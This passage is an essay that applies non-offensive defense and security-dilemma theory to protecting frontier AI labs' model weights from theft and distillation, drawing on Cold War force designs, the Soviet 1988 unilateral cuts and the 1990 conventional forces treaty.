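# Non-offensive defense and the security of frontier AI labs

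## The security dilemma, defense-only postures and AI model weights

Non-offensive defense (NOD) is a military posture in which a country can repel an attack but lacks the means to invade. European peace researchers, most of them West German, developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, while NATO and the Warsaw Pact faced each other across a divided Germany. They reasoned that a country able only to defend itself would give its neighbors no reason to arm against it.

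Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, face a protection problem with some of the same features. Their most valuable possession is a set of numbers, the model weights, and whoever copies those numbers can run the model. Where governments count leading models among the sources of national strength, a rival country may see a lab's measures against theft as an effort to gain a permanent lead. Applying NOD to these measures means reasoning by analogy. The two literatures developed separately, one about tank divisions and the other about computer security, so each part of the analogy needs checking.

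### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each fears attack or domination and gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to fear them. This can happen even if nobody wants a war. Herz regarded the nuclear standoff of 1950 as an extreme case of a problem as old as human society.

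Robert Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a householder can put bars on the windows without worrying anyone but criminals. States seldom have such a harmless way to protect themselves. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut any country off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, British leaders saw it as a threat to Britain and often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to German trade.

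Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on two variables. One is the balance between attack and defense, meaning whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. Part of this balance is cost. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces for less than a dollar, an arms race tends to settle down. The rest is timing, since a state that does better by striking first will be tempted to do so in a crisis. Beliefs about the balance matter as much as the balance itself. In 1914 most European governments thought attackers had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns favored defenders.

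The other variable is whether the means of protecting a state differ from the means of attacking its neighbors. If they differ, peaceful states can recognize each other. They also get warning when a neighbor starts buying equipment for an invasion, and they can agree to ban such equipment. Jervis thought this variable was the more powerful one, because an advantage for defense only softens the dilemma, while a clear difference between defense and attack nearly abolishes it. He combined the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

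| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states end up behaving like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often find policies compatible with each other's security |
| **Attack and defense look different** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; states get warning of it | Doubly stable |

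Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, in which offense has the advantage and offensive forces can't be distinguished from defensive ones. Jervis judged that most of history belongs in the top right-hand cell, where defense has the advantage but the two kinds of forces still can't be distinguished. This is because fortifications usually favor the defender, but the armies that support them can also attack.

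Strong defenses do not always reassure others, even when everyone can see that they are defensive, because aggressors want protection too. Jervis cites Churchill's report that in 1936 the German foreign minister said the countries of Central Europe would begin to rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and they saw that France could not get in. Although the forts could not move, they would leave Germany freer to act in the east.

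### Common security and non-offensive defense

In the early 1980s, the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues proposed a political answer to the security dilemma. Its members came from both Cold War alliances, neutral states and the developing world. Its chairman, the Swedish politician Olof Palme, told the United Nations General Assembly that military superiority could no longer make any nation safe, because a nation remains vulnerable to nuclear attack however many weapons it acquires (*Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, 1982). Palme accepted that every nation has a right to a secure existence, but he wanted parity to replace the search for superiority as the guiding principle.

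The commission called this principle common security, meaning that neither of two adversaries can be secure unless both are. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Policies for Common Security* (1985) quotes the central claim of the commission's report, that "States can no longer seek security at each other's expense". The principle need not rest on goodwill. The Danish researcher Bjørn Møller, in *Common Security and Non-Offensive Defence as Guidelines for Defence Planning* (1996), read it as prudence, since a state that pursues its own interests sensibly will think at least two steps ahead and consider how its adversary will respond.

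NOD is the military side of this policy. Møller, who coined the term, defined it in two senses. In the absolute sense, it is the goal of a posture and strategy with enough capability to defend and none to attack. In the relative sense, it is a process in which a state strengthens its defenses while reducing its capacity for attack, so states that will never reach the goal can still use the idea. If both sides take this process far enough, each side's defense becomes stronger than the other's attack. Several competing designs for West Germany's forces aimed at this condition.

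Møller described the expected gains in a second article, *UN Military Demands and Non-Offensive Defense* (1996). A rival that sees no threat has no security reason to match each arms purchase, and in a crisis it has no reason to strike first out of fear of being attacked. The resulting confidence can also enable cooperation outside military affairs.

Møller denied that any weapon is defensive in itself. An invading army needs anti-tank and air defense weapons, and a defending army may need tanks to drive an invader out. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering the battlefield. Møller therefore applied the distinction between offensive and defensive to strategy and to the military posture as a whole. A strategy is offensive if it calls for carrying the war into the enemy's country, and defensive if it is limited to repelling the attack and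 restoring the old border. A posture is offensive if its weapons, supply lines and organization would allow an offensive strategy to work.

The answer also depends on place. Tank divisions were the main worry in Central Europe, whereas Japan has more to fear from ships, aircraft and missiles. Some analysts concluded that the whole distinction is subjective, but Møller thought this went too far. He argued that experts would agree that one posture suits large cross-border operations better than another in a particular setting, and that evidence could prove such a judgment wrong.

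In *Transarmament* (1984), the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung reached much the same conclusion from the opposite starting point. He defined defensive weapons by their physical properties, as weapons whose range and area of destruction are so limited that a country can essentially use them only on its own soil. He then faced the objection that every country needs some minimum ability to hit an attacker's forces before they arrive, which his definition would class as offensive. He concluded that the defensive character has to rest on the overall posture.

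Møller noted that common security made sense in a standoff where neither superpower could hope for outright victory. Where a strong state can decisively defeat a weak one, seeking security at the weak state's expense becomes feasible again. A government that expects a lead in AI to become decisive is in a similar position, and has less reason to care whether its rivals feel safe.

### Model weights, theft and distillation

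A current AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model performs well. Training takes a lot of computing power, data and skilled work, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the weights as the end product of that investment. They are still a computer file, however. Many labs keep their weights closed, which means that the file stays on the lab's servers while customers send requests to the model over the internet and receive its answers.

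A thief who obtains a model's weights avoids the investment needed to develop it. 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a podcast interview with a researcher at RAND, a US research organization, says the thief would then need only some computing power, some expertise and perhaps details of the model's design. It also says many of the lab's other precautions would no longer apply, because a lab can monitor customers' requests through its own service but cannot monitor a copy on someone else's machines. *AI Security Priorities* adds that a thief could strip out the model's safeguards and distribute the result widely.

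Stealing model weights differs from seizing territory because the thief can take a copy and leave the owner with the original. The lab can go on using and selling the model, perhaps without knowing that a copy exists, but it loses control over who runs the model and any advantage it had from being the only one able to. *AI Security Priorities* says a country could lose years of technological advantage this way, and warns that theft would also make the race between countries worse.

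The analogy weakens once weights have been stolen. A successful non-offensive defense expels the invader and restores the old border. Undoing the theft of weights would require finding and deleting every copy, which would mean breaking into the thief's systems. Jervis listed the recovery of lost territory among the reasons why even peaceful states want offensive weapons. Recovering weights is less likely to succeed than recovering territory and is offensive from the first step, so a defense-only approach has to rely almost entirely on measures taken before a theft.

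The difficulty of protecting model weights depends on who is trying to steal them, which could be anyone from an amateur hacker to a state intelligence service. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for RAND, ranked by the strength of the attacker each should stop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, security varies across the industry and may fall short against sophisticated attackers. Labs could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because copying a file leaves the original in place and victims have reasons to keep quiet. In Jervis's terms, offense may well have the advantage over defense at present, at least when the attacker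 is a capable state.

A competitor can also try to copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model large numbers of requests and trains another model on the answers. The new model has its own weights and imitates the original more or less well. Stealing the weights requires a break-in or a disloyal insider, whereas distillation can begin with an ordinary customer account. Labs guard against theft by controlling their machines and staff, but those controls don't stop distillation, which labs guard against by watching how customers use the model.

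### Four questions to put to a protective measure

*Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an undated forum note, applies Jervis's variables to AI research. It treats work on capabilities as offense and work on safety as defense, and places the field in Jervis's "doubly dangerous" world because outsiders cannot tell which of the two an organization is investing in. Its author calls the analogy weak. The note does not discuss the protection of model weights, which is closer to what Jervis had in mind because it involves an owner, an intruder and an asset to protect.

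Four questions help apply the older ideas to a particular measure. The list is a working tool that draws on Jervis, Møller and Palme, but none of the three wrote it, and it is not a published test.

*Reach* is whether the measure acts only on the defender's own systems and staff. This criterion comes from Jervis, who held that the essence of defense is keeping the other side out of one's territory. A purely defensive weapon, such as a fort, does this without being able to enter the other side's land. Galtung's criterion of limited range is similar.

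*Separability* is whether the defender can have the protection without adding to, or relying on, means of attack. This criterion draws on Jervis's second variable and Møller's relative definition of NOD, under which defense grows while offense shrinks. Møller believed that armies could usually achieve this because he agreed with Clausewitz that defense is inherently the stronger form of combat. Computer security has no general rule that defense is stronger.

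*Visibility* is whether a rival can tell from outside what a measure is for. A harmless defense may still cause alarm if nobody abroad can see that it is harmless. All the benefits Jervis expected from a difference between attack and defense depend on the other side noticing that difference, and Møller wanted arms purchases to be unmistakably defensive for the same reason.

A defensive measure meets the criterion of *reciprocity* if the defender would accept its rival doing the same. This is the simplest form of common security. A state that claims a protection for itself but resents other states having it is seeking security at their expense, which Palme's commission wanted states to stop doing.

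### A hardware lock on a server

A lock built into the server that holds the weights can let the model run on that machine while preventing anyone from copying the weights off it. Its reach is defensive, because it acts on the lab's own equipment and on people who try to tamper with it, much like Jervis's bars on the window.

The lock itself is also separable from attack, because nobody can use it to break into a foreign network. But Møller insists on judging the posture as a whole, so what the lock protects matters too. Some models are dual-use, meaning that their abilities, such as finding flaws in software, serve both protection and attack. A lab or government that keeps such a model for its own use is protecting a possible weapon, and a rival might see the lock as something like the German forts of 1936.

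A foreign government can learn nothing from a device inside a server in a guarded building, and publishing the design would show how the device works but not why the owner wants it. However, *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware custody of weights could support verification between states by giving them a basis for commitments about where a model runs and who has access to it. Rivals would then have to trust the hardware or inspect it, and inspection is risky for a lab that is trying to keep people out.

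An American lab loses nothing if a Chinese lab protects its model weights in the same way, and may gain if the protections keep a dangerous model away from criminals. An American intelligence agency that hoped to copy the Chinese model would see them as a loss. A government that wants to keep weights from terrorists can hope its rival succeeds in doing the same, but one that wants to preserve a lead can tolerate the rival's protections only while the rival is behind.

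## Force designs for West Germany that could defend but not invade

In the 1980s NATO planned to answer a Soviet invasion of West Germany with armored counterattacks and strikes far behind the front, and it refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first. A dispute over new American nuclear missiles led many West Europeans to question this posture. *Alternative Defense* (Dean, 1987) describes a steady stream of proposals to replace it.

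*After Conventional Cuts* (Conetta and Knight, 1990) explains why NATO's existing plans were dangerous in a crisis. NATO held much of its armor well back from the border, so commanders would want to move mechanized battalions 50 kilometers or more east as tension rose. Soviet planners could mistake this for the start of an attack. If NATO's politicians delayed the move to ease tension, they risked leaving their forces unready. The large armored units were also attractive targets for a first strike.

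Horst Afheldt, whom Møller credits more than anyone else with inventing NOD, based his design on the theory of nuclear deterrence, which holds that a crisis is safer when neither side can gain by striking first. He applied this to conventional forces, which he thought should pose no threat that would give an enemy a reason to strike first and should offer few targets worth striking. To limit the targets, he wanted to divide the army into very small units spread evenly across the country.

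Afheldt also proposed a test that closely resembles the criterion of reciprocity. Unterseher, in *Ukraine* (2024), quotes Afheldt's adaptation of Kant's categorical imperative, under which a state should arm itself only in ways that could become a principle for every state's armament. Large tank armies fail this test because if every state had one, every state would have to fear invasion.

Afheldt's 1976 design had no mobile units. Small infantry teams with anti-tank guided missiles would stay on constant alert throughout a deep zone. Rocket artillery at fixed sites further back would concentrate its fire wherever attackers threatened to break through. The Study Group on Alternative Security Policy (SAS), a European group of soldiers, politicians, and scientific and military experts, started from this design but came to doubt an army that relied on one weapon and one tactic. Afheldt added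 some mobile armor to his design in 1983.

### The spider and the web

The study group wanted the flexibility of armored forces without the threat of invasion, so it proposed making the armor depend on a fixed network at home. *The spiderweb defense* (Grin and Unterseher, 1988) sets out the plan for the ground forces. The "web" would consist of 450 light infantry battalions with about 300,000 soldiers, all West German. The "spider" would be 150 mobile battalions, 70 of them West German and the rest from NATO allies. With their artillery and supply troops, the mobile forces would number 200,000. West Germany would need about 800,000 people in wartime, some 200,000 fewer than under existing plans.

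A strip of sensors and minefields 14 kilometers deep would run along the border, and the web would extend up to 72 kilometers behind it. A third of the infantry battalions, made up entirely of active soldiers, would hold the front half of the web, so it would be manned even in a surprise attack. The other two thirds would hold the rear half. Three quarters of their soldiers would be reservists from the surrounding area, who could be in position within a day. Resistance would therefore grow as an attacker advanced, an idea the group took from the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart.

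As Conetta and Knight describe the plan, artillery would fire on the attackers as they crossed the sensor strip. Once the attackers entered the web, infantry in prepared positions would report their location and slow them with mines and obstacles. Attackers who spread out would make little progress, so they would have to concentrate, which would reveal the main direction of their advance. Mobile units would then make short attacks on the flanks, force the column into a bottleneck, block it and surround it. The study group calculated in 1988 that its forces could defeat any likely Warsaw Pact attack within 35 to 45 kilometers of the border.

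The infantry would also run the supply depots, the underground communications cables and much of the reconnaissance. The mobile units would therefore need few supply columns of their own, but they would lose all of this support if they crossed the border. Grin and Unterseher concluded that the spider "would be unable to operate outside the web". In his later book, Unterseher admits that a crossing cannot be ruled out completely, and says only that it would make no military sense.

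The later claim is easier to support. A government that wanted to invade could buy trucks and mobile radio equipment for its armored units, but this would take time, and other countries could notice. The design therefore gives neighbors warning, one of the benefits Jervis expected from a clear difference between attack and defense.

A hardware lock on a server would tie a dual-use model to that server, much as the spider depends on its web. But the model could still help its owner break into foreign networks without leaving the building, whereas a tank has to cross the border to do harm.

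### Fire barriers, missing parts and tank-free zones

Other designers wanted to stop an attack at the border with a barrier of automated fire, supported by fortifications and obstacles. Møller considered such a force strictly defensive, even with long-range missiles, as long as it had no mobile ground troops, because missiles cannot take and hold territory. But a neighbor might still fear the missiles because they can destroy airfields and command posts, and an army that expects such an attack has a reason to strike first.

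One barrier design, by Albrecht von Müller, failed the criterion of reach. According to Conetta and Knight, its fire zone began 5 kilometers inside West Germany and extended up to 50 kilometers into East Germany. A belt of light infantry 25 kilometers deep, with 40,000 active soldiers and 80,000 reservists, lay behind the fire zone, and NATO's armored units remained behind the infantry in nearly their existing numbers. Conetta and Knight objected that a thin layer of infantry would not reassure anyone worried about the tanks behind it. They preferred the spider-and-web model because it made the armored units lighter and placed them inside the network they depended on.

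A cheaper approach was to leave out one component that an invasion needs, such as mobile air defenses or river-crossing equipment. An army without that component could still use its tanks at home, where it has fixed air defenses and knows which bridges it can use. But a government could buy the missing component later, so its neighbors would have to keep watching for it.

Some proposals kept tanks in service but tried to rule out a surprise attack. One was to withdraw tanks from the border and leave a zone there to infantry with anti-tank weapons, so that any tank entering the zone would serve as a warning. Another was to lower the readiness of the whole army by relying more on reservists, or by keeping ammunition apart from weapons and troops apart from their equipment.

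Møller pointed out that both proposals could backfire in a crisis. A government that feared an attack would send its tanks back to the border, and the other side could easily read this as preparation for an invasion. He concluded that it may be safer to keep tanks ready for action near where they would fight and hold the infantry, which threatens nobody, in reserve. This gives up much of the warning that a tank-free zone provides. The spider-and-web model partly avoids this tradeoff. Its armored units are already inside the web, and a government can call up the web infantry without alarming its neighbors because these soldiers have little mobility.

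### Mutual defensive superiority

The condition these designs aimed at, in which each side's defense beats the other's attack, is what Møller calls mutual defensive superiority. Let D stand for a country's strength when it defends its own territory, and O for its strength when it attacks. Countries A and B have reached it when

D(A) > O(B) and D(B) > O(A)

Science for Peace's *The Non-Offensive Defense of Europe*, a review of magazine articles from 1988, credits the Danish researcher Anders Boserup with the point that stability depends much more on this kind of imbalance than on equal forces.

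Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that an attack succeeds whenever the attacker's O is larger than the defender's D.

| | A's defense | A's attack | B's defense | B's attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal forces built for attack | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 | Whoever attacks first wins |
| Equal forces built for defense | 110 | 50 | 110 | 50 | Neither can win by attacking |
| Unequal forces built for defense | 90 | 40 | 150 | 80 | Neither can win by attacking |
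| Small country beside a large one | 30 | 10 | 150 | 80 | B can invade A |

Parity is neither sufficient nor necessary for stability. In the first row the two countries are equal, yet each would win by attacking and lose by waiting. Their defense is weak because they keep their forces in large units that a first strike could destroy. In a crisis both have a reason to attack first, even if neither wants a war. In the third row B is much stronger than A, but A is safe because its defense of 90 exceeds B's attack of 80.

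Møller had little faith in arms control based on parity, partly because governments cannot agree on how to compare different weapons and tend to assume the worst about their rivals. His own inequality has the same problem. In the third row, if A overestimates B's attack by 15 percent, it will count 92 instead of 80 and believe it is in danger. Meeting the inequality will reassure both sides only if the margins are larger than such errors.

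### Why defense might be stronger, and when it is not

A country can afford wide margins only if defense costs less than attack. Military planners often assume that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through a prepared position. Defenders can build obstacles, store supplies in advance, train on the ground where they will fight, and spread out more than an attacker can. Møller adds that a country saves a lot of money by doing without the transport and long-range weapons an invasion requires, and can spend the savings on defense.

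He also says that the three-to-one rule applies to single engagements, not to campaigns or whole wars, and that it fails when the attacker achieves surprise. Møller cites the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz as an authority on the strength of defense, but Clausewitz did not think a defender should stop at the border. As Unterseher acknowledges, Clausewitz wanted a successful defense to turn quickly into an attack, which he called "the flashing sword of retaliation". NOD keeps the defense but drops the attack that follows. Grin and Unterseher justified this change by arguing that a counteroffensive into Warsaw Pact territory could provoke a nuclear response.

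As evidence, Unterseher cites wars in which weaker defenders did well on their own ground. When the Soviet Union invaded Finland in 1939, it suffered an estimated 200,000 or more casualties, about eight times as many as the Finns. In 1979 China sent 80,000 elite soldiers and 1,000 tanks into northern Vietnam, where they faced mainly construction troops with light weapons and explosives. China needed almost five weeks to reach an objective it had probably hoped to reach in days, and lost 20,000 to 25,000 soldiers.

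These cases show that a light, dispersed defense can inflict heavy losses on an invader, but they offer less support for the claim that it can stop an invasion. The Soviet Union obtained the territory it had demanded from Finland, and China captured the city of Lang Son before withdrawing. The Vietnamese also fought in mountains, whereas much of northern Germany is open plain.

### Simulations and artillery

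Researchers at the university of the West German armed forces in Munich tested some of these ideas by computer in the 1980s. According to Unterseher, the study group's denser web wore down attackers considerably better than Afheldt's original design. Conetta and Knight report that the tests also found that web infantry fighting without mobile units could wear down three successive Soviet regiments before they got 80 kilometers into the country. A mobile cavalry unit about the size of a battalion, with artillery support but no web, could do the same within 20 kilometers.

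These results leave the central claim untested, although Conetta and Knight regard them as supportive. The study group argued that the web and the spider are much stronger together than apart, but these two runs tested each alone. At 80 kilometers the attackers would have been close to the rear edge of the web. The cavalry stopped them much sooner, although its artillery support makes the comparison uneven. If this pattern is right, the units that contribute most to the defense are also best suited to attack, which makes separability harder to achieve. Conetta and Knight thought that many more simulations and field trials were needed.

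Military critics doubted that light infantry could survive. David Gates expressed the general suspicion in the title of an essay, "Nonoffensive Defense: A Strategic Contradiction?" In one of the critics' scenarios, a massive artillery barrage would open a corridor through the web for tanks. In a 1976 simulation by the West German army's infantry school, such a barrage inflicted 30 percent losses on infantry in ordinary trenches and 10 percent on squads with overhead cover.

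Conetta and Knight replied with a calculation based on Soviet artillery tables, in which a battalion spread over 7 square kilometers loses an estimated 3 percent of its soldiers for every 100 tons of shells. A web battalion near the border would occupy 144 square kilometers, about twenty times as much ground. If losses fell in proportion, they would be about 0.14 percent per 100 tons. They assumed a more cautious 0.7 percent. At that rate an attacker would need nearly 4,300 tons to inflict 30 percent losses, the level at which planners usually count a unit as out of action.

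They also assumed that web battalions could keep fighting until they had lost half their soldiers, because their small teams do not depend on one another. Inflicting those losses would take more than 7,000 tons of artillery ammunition per battalion. Clearing a corridor 12 kilometers wide and 36 kilometers deep would use up most of the artillery ammunition available to a Soviet army. The calculation makes the barrage look much less promising, but it depends heavily on the figure of 0.7 percent, which is a guess.

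Conetta and Knight took more seriously an attack in which artillery keeps the web's soldiers under cover while enemy infantry moves in. A study by the Dutch defense ministry had found that such an attack could badly weaken defenses built mainly to stop tanks. They answered that most of the dispersed teams would escape the barrage and could then direct artillery onto the exposed attackers, and that mobile units would arrive to finish the fight. This reply works for the spider-and-web model but helps little with a design like Afheldt's first one, which had no mobile units.

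### Lost ground, small neighbors and allies

Grin and Unterseher thought a defense confined to its own territory could still hold the initiative. In their view, a defender has the initiative if it determines the problems the attacker must solve, and it can do that with a web of hidden obstacles and sudden counterattacks, without a large mobile army. They thought people who saw such a defense as leaving the initiative to the attacker were confusing initiative with movement.

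Their answer does not cover territory that the attacker has already taken. Invaders who have time to dig in gain many of the defender's advantages, and Møller conceded that driving them out takes substantial offensive forces. Early in 2024, when Russia held almost a fifth of Ukraine, Unterseher doubted that Ukraine could regain the offensive against an opponent with prepared fortifications. He still proposed a modern version of the web for Ukraine, in which precision artillery would replace most of the infantry and 39 light mobile battalions would operate under its cover. He hoped this could help Ukraine gradually recover territory and protect it afterwards.

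Another problem is that a large country needs forces that can travel long distances to protect its own territory, and the same forces can reach a small neighbor. Making these forces depend on a network of domestic depots helps, since Russian forces would then move more easily within Russia than in Estonia, but it does not make Estonia safe. Møller judged that the Baltic states could never withstand a determined Russian attack alone, even if Russia restructured its forces for defense (the last row of the table). Small countries would need nuclear weapons, allies or an international guarantee, and he regarded the spread of nuclear weapons as deplorable.

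Allies need long-range forces to reach a country under attack, but NOD is supposed to eliminate those forces. Møller suggested dividing them among several countries. One might contribute aircraft carriers, another fighter-bombers and a third the supply services. Together they could help a victim and retake lost territory, but none could mount an invasion alone. Each country's safety would then depend on whether its partners showed up. A rival may also see the combined force as a threat, and Møller himself warned that alliances tend to reproduce the security dilemma on a larger scale.

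Stephen Flanagan, an analyst at the US National Defense University, worried about what would happen if Soviet policy changed back. He and Andrew Hamilton wrote in 1988 (quoted by Conetta and Knight) that arms control was "unlikely to diminish Western military requirements substantially", because the Soviet Union could bring withdrawn forces back relatively easily. Science for Peace replied that once both alliances had restructured, the Soviet Union would take longer to rebuild its ability to attack than NATO would take to adjust its defenses. The review doesn't estimate how long either would take, and its argument holds only if NATO notices the buildup early and its members agree on a response.

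## The Soviet force cuts of 1988 and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe

West Germany adopted none of these designs. The Soviet Union carried out the largest trial of the ideas behind them. In December 1988 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would withdraw tanks and river-crossing units from Eastern Europe without waiting for NATO to do the same. No war followed, so the episode can show whether a more defensive posture reassures a rival, but not whether it would stop an invasion.

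### How the idea reached Moscow

NOD reached Moscow partly through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control. Boserup, the Danish advocate of defensive imbalance, led a Pugwash working group on conventional forces with Robert Neild of Cambridge University and Albrecht von Müller, the designer of the fire barrier. Andrei Kokoshin, deputy director of the Institute of the USA and Canada, which advised the Soviet government, took part in its discussions. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel recalls that Kokoshin soon became a leading proponent of NOD in Moscow. When von Hippel spoke at a Moscow conference in February 1987, with Gorbachev in the audience, Kokoshin made sure that the talk covered NOD. Von Hippel knew that Soviet reformers were using him to lend foreign support to their proposals.

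That October, von Hippel, Boserup, Neild and von Müller wrote to Gorbachev. The Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control in Europe* (1988) prints their letter and his reply. The four argued that smaller forces with the same composition would still be built for attack and still cause fear. They proposed cutting strike aircraft, tanks, armed helicopters and long-range artillery between the Atlantic and the Urals to equal levels, well below what the weaker side then had. They also asked the Soviet government to publish its own weapons figures, because independent analysts had only NATO's estimates. Gorbachev answered in November. He understood their aim to be for both sides to keep "the basic capability for non-offensive defense", and said this was very close to his own understanding.

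The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced other ways NOD ideas reached the Soviet Union in *Unarmed Forces*, his history of transnational peace movements. He interviewed Kokoshin in 1990 and concluded that Kokoshin had been particularly influenced by Unterseher, co-author of the spider-and-web plan. Evangelista also found that Lev Mendelevich, the Soviet ambassador to Denmark and later head of the foreign ministry's planning directorate, had his embassy staff collect Danish and German writing on NOD.

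Knight (2026), in *Beyond pleasant lunches*, adds that a Soviet embassy attaché in Bonn invited Unterseher to lunch in January 1987 and asked for unpublished papers. Unterseher correctly suspected that the man worked for the KGB, but he handed the papers over because he used only open sources and wanted Moscow to read them. Knight, a friend and colleague of Unterseher, acknowledges that he could not establish who in Moscow had asked for the papers and found no clear evidence that Kokoshin briefed Gorbachev in person. Gorbachev's letter is better evidence. It shows that he knew the idea and endorsed it a year before he acted, although a friendly reply to four foreign scientists did not commit him to anything.

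### What Gorbachev announced

Gorbachev told the United Nations on December 7, 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years. Under the plan in *Mikhail Gorbachev's Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly*, six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991 and disband. Soviet forces in those countries would shrink by 50,000 people and 5,000 tanks, and would lose their assault-landing and assault river-crossing units. The cuts in Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft. The remaining divisions would get an "unambiguously defensive" structure.

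US intelligence agencies compared these promises with the forces in place. The figures below come from the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989). The first two rows also draw on a scorecard from the same period in the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The tank figure for Eastern Europe includes 300 tanks that Moscow added later.

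| Soviet forces | In place | Announced cut | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks in Eastern Europe | 10,800 | 5,300 | 49% |
| Troops in Eastern Europe | 565,000 | 50,000 | 9% |
| Tanks, Atlantic to the Urals | 44,000 | 10,000 | 23% |
| Artillery, Atlantic to the Urals | 52,500 | 8,500 | 16% |
| Combat aircraft, Atlantic to the Urals | 11,500 | 800 | 7% |

Gorbachev was removing half the tanks nearest to NATO but fewer than a tenth of the soldiers. This was a step toward NOD in Møller's relative sense, because it took away far more of the means of attack than of the means of defense.

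### Pontoons and totals

The totals alone would not have reassured a NATO planner, because the Warsaw Pact would have kept a large enough advantage that it might still attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* calculated that the Pact would still have twice as many tanks as NATO between the Atlantic and the Urals, and two and a half times as much artillery.

The river-crossing units were better evidence of what the Soviet forces were for. NATO would probably blow up bridges as it retreated, so an invading tank army would have to bring its own. Withdrawing these units applied the design that leaves out one component an invasion needs. A month earlier, according to the diary of his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev had reminded the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, that it kept powerful armored forces in East Germany "plus pontoon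 forces". He asked how anyone in the West could believe that Soviet doctrine was defensive with all this hanging over them.

Withdrawing the tanks reduced Soviet fighting power more than withdrawing the river-crossing units did. The National Intelligence Council judged that the Warsaw Pact would be less able to attack because it would lose half the tanks in Eastern Europe, and the Council gave the crossing units no special weight. It also reported that some of their equipment had apparently gone to units staying in East Germany. Pontoons are easier to bring back than tank divisions, so removing the pontoons would have meant little if the tanks had stayed.

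### What made the signal believable

Any government can promise not to attack, including one that plans to. A signal is informative when an aggressor would be unwilling to send it because doing so would spoil its plan. Political scientists call this a costly signal. The Soviet cuts were meant to save money, but they were costly in this sense because the Soviet Union gave up the option of attacking at short notice and some of its control over its allies.

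The National Intelligence Council judged that the remaining forces would need "a massive and lengthy mobilization" before they could mount a deep offensive. They could still attack on a smaller scale and hold off NATO until reinforcements arrived. This nearly meets the criterion of separability, since the Soviet Union gave up much of its ability to attack and kept an adequate defense.

Minutes in the National Security Archive's *Politburo Session* (1988) show Soviet leaders arguing, three weeks after the speech, over how visible to make the cuts. The defense ministry wanted to say that the remaining forces would become "more" defensive. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, objected that Gorbachev had promised an unequivocally defensive structure, and warned that critics would catch every difference between words and deeds. He wanted to publish a withdrawal schedule and be as open as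 possible about cuts on Soviet territory too. The defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, asked whether they had to reveal the whole structure of the army for the sake of openness. He was raising the usual objection to visibility, that disclosures that reassure a rival also give him military information.

Foreign governments could check much of the withdrawal without Yazov's help. By September 1989, about halfway through the period, the National Intelligence Council believed that up to 2,800 tanks, three tank divisions, four air assault units and two river-crossing units had left Eastern Europe. Withdrawing whole units made the cuts easier to check. The Federation of American Scientists had noted that troop numbers are among the hardest things to verify, and it cited a congressional report that found the US could monitor the withdrawal of whole units without significant problems.

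Checking also exposed what the Soviet Union had not done. In January 1989 Marshal Akhromeyev said that all 5,000 tanks withdrawn from Eastern Europe would be destroyed. By May the chief of the general staff was reserving the right to keep them. The National Intelligence Council found that the withdrawn tanks were replacing older models in Soviet units, and that the divisions in Eastern Europe were gaining artillery and might eventually need some 2,000 more armored troop carriers. The council still concluded that the withdrawal was real. Because the cuts were unilateral, no agreement obliged Moscow to finish them or prevented it from sending the tanks back.

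### How long Washington doubted

The announcement surprised US analysts. According to the National Security Archive (2008), they had judged in an intelligence estimate two weeks earlier that Moscow would rather trade cuts with NATO, and that it might present a reorganization meant to improve its units as a unilateral cut. Doug MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke. He said that if his office had predicted a week earlier that Moscow would cut 500,000 troops, "we would have been told we were crazy." He had struggled to get people to consider even a prediction of 50,000 to 60,000.

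Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to President-elect George H. W. Bush, later described the speech as largely rhetorical. He opposed an early summit because he expected Gorbachev to use the good feeling it produced to weaken Western resolve. Knight quotes a CIA assessment from the week before the speech that similarly described bold Soviet initiatives as a "greater challenge for the West".

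Ten months after Gorbachev's speech, the National Intelligence Council accepted that the tanks were leaving, but it still listed a relaxation of NATO's defense efforts among his aims. The National Security Archive argues that this caution delayed arms reductions by at least a year, including a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Bush did not sign until 1991. It is hard to know whether the treaty could have been ready in 1989, since the US Navy and others had already held it up under Reagan. But the delay suggests that a rival can see a defensive change for itself and still not be reassured.

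### The 1990 treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) turned one side's cuts into limits on both. Talks began in March 1989, and 22 states signed the treaty in November 1990. Its stated aims were a stable balance at lower levels and an end to the ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could keep:

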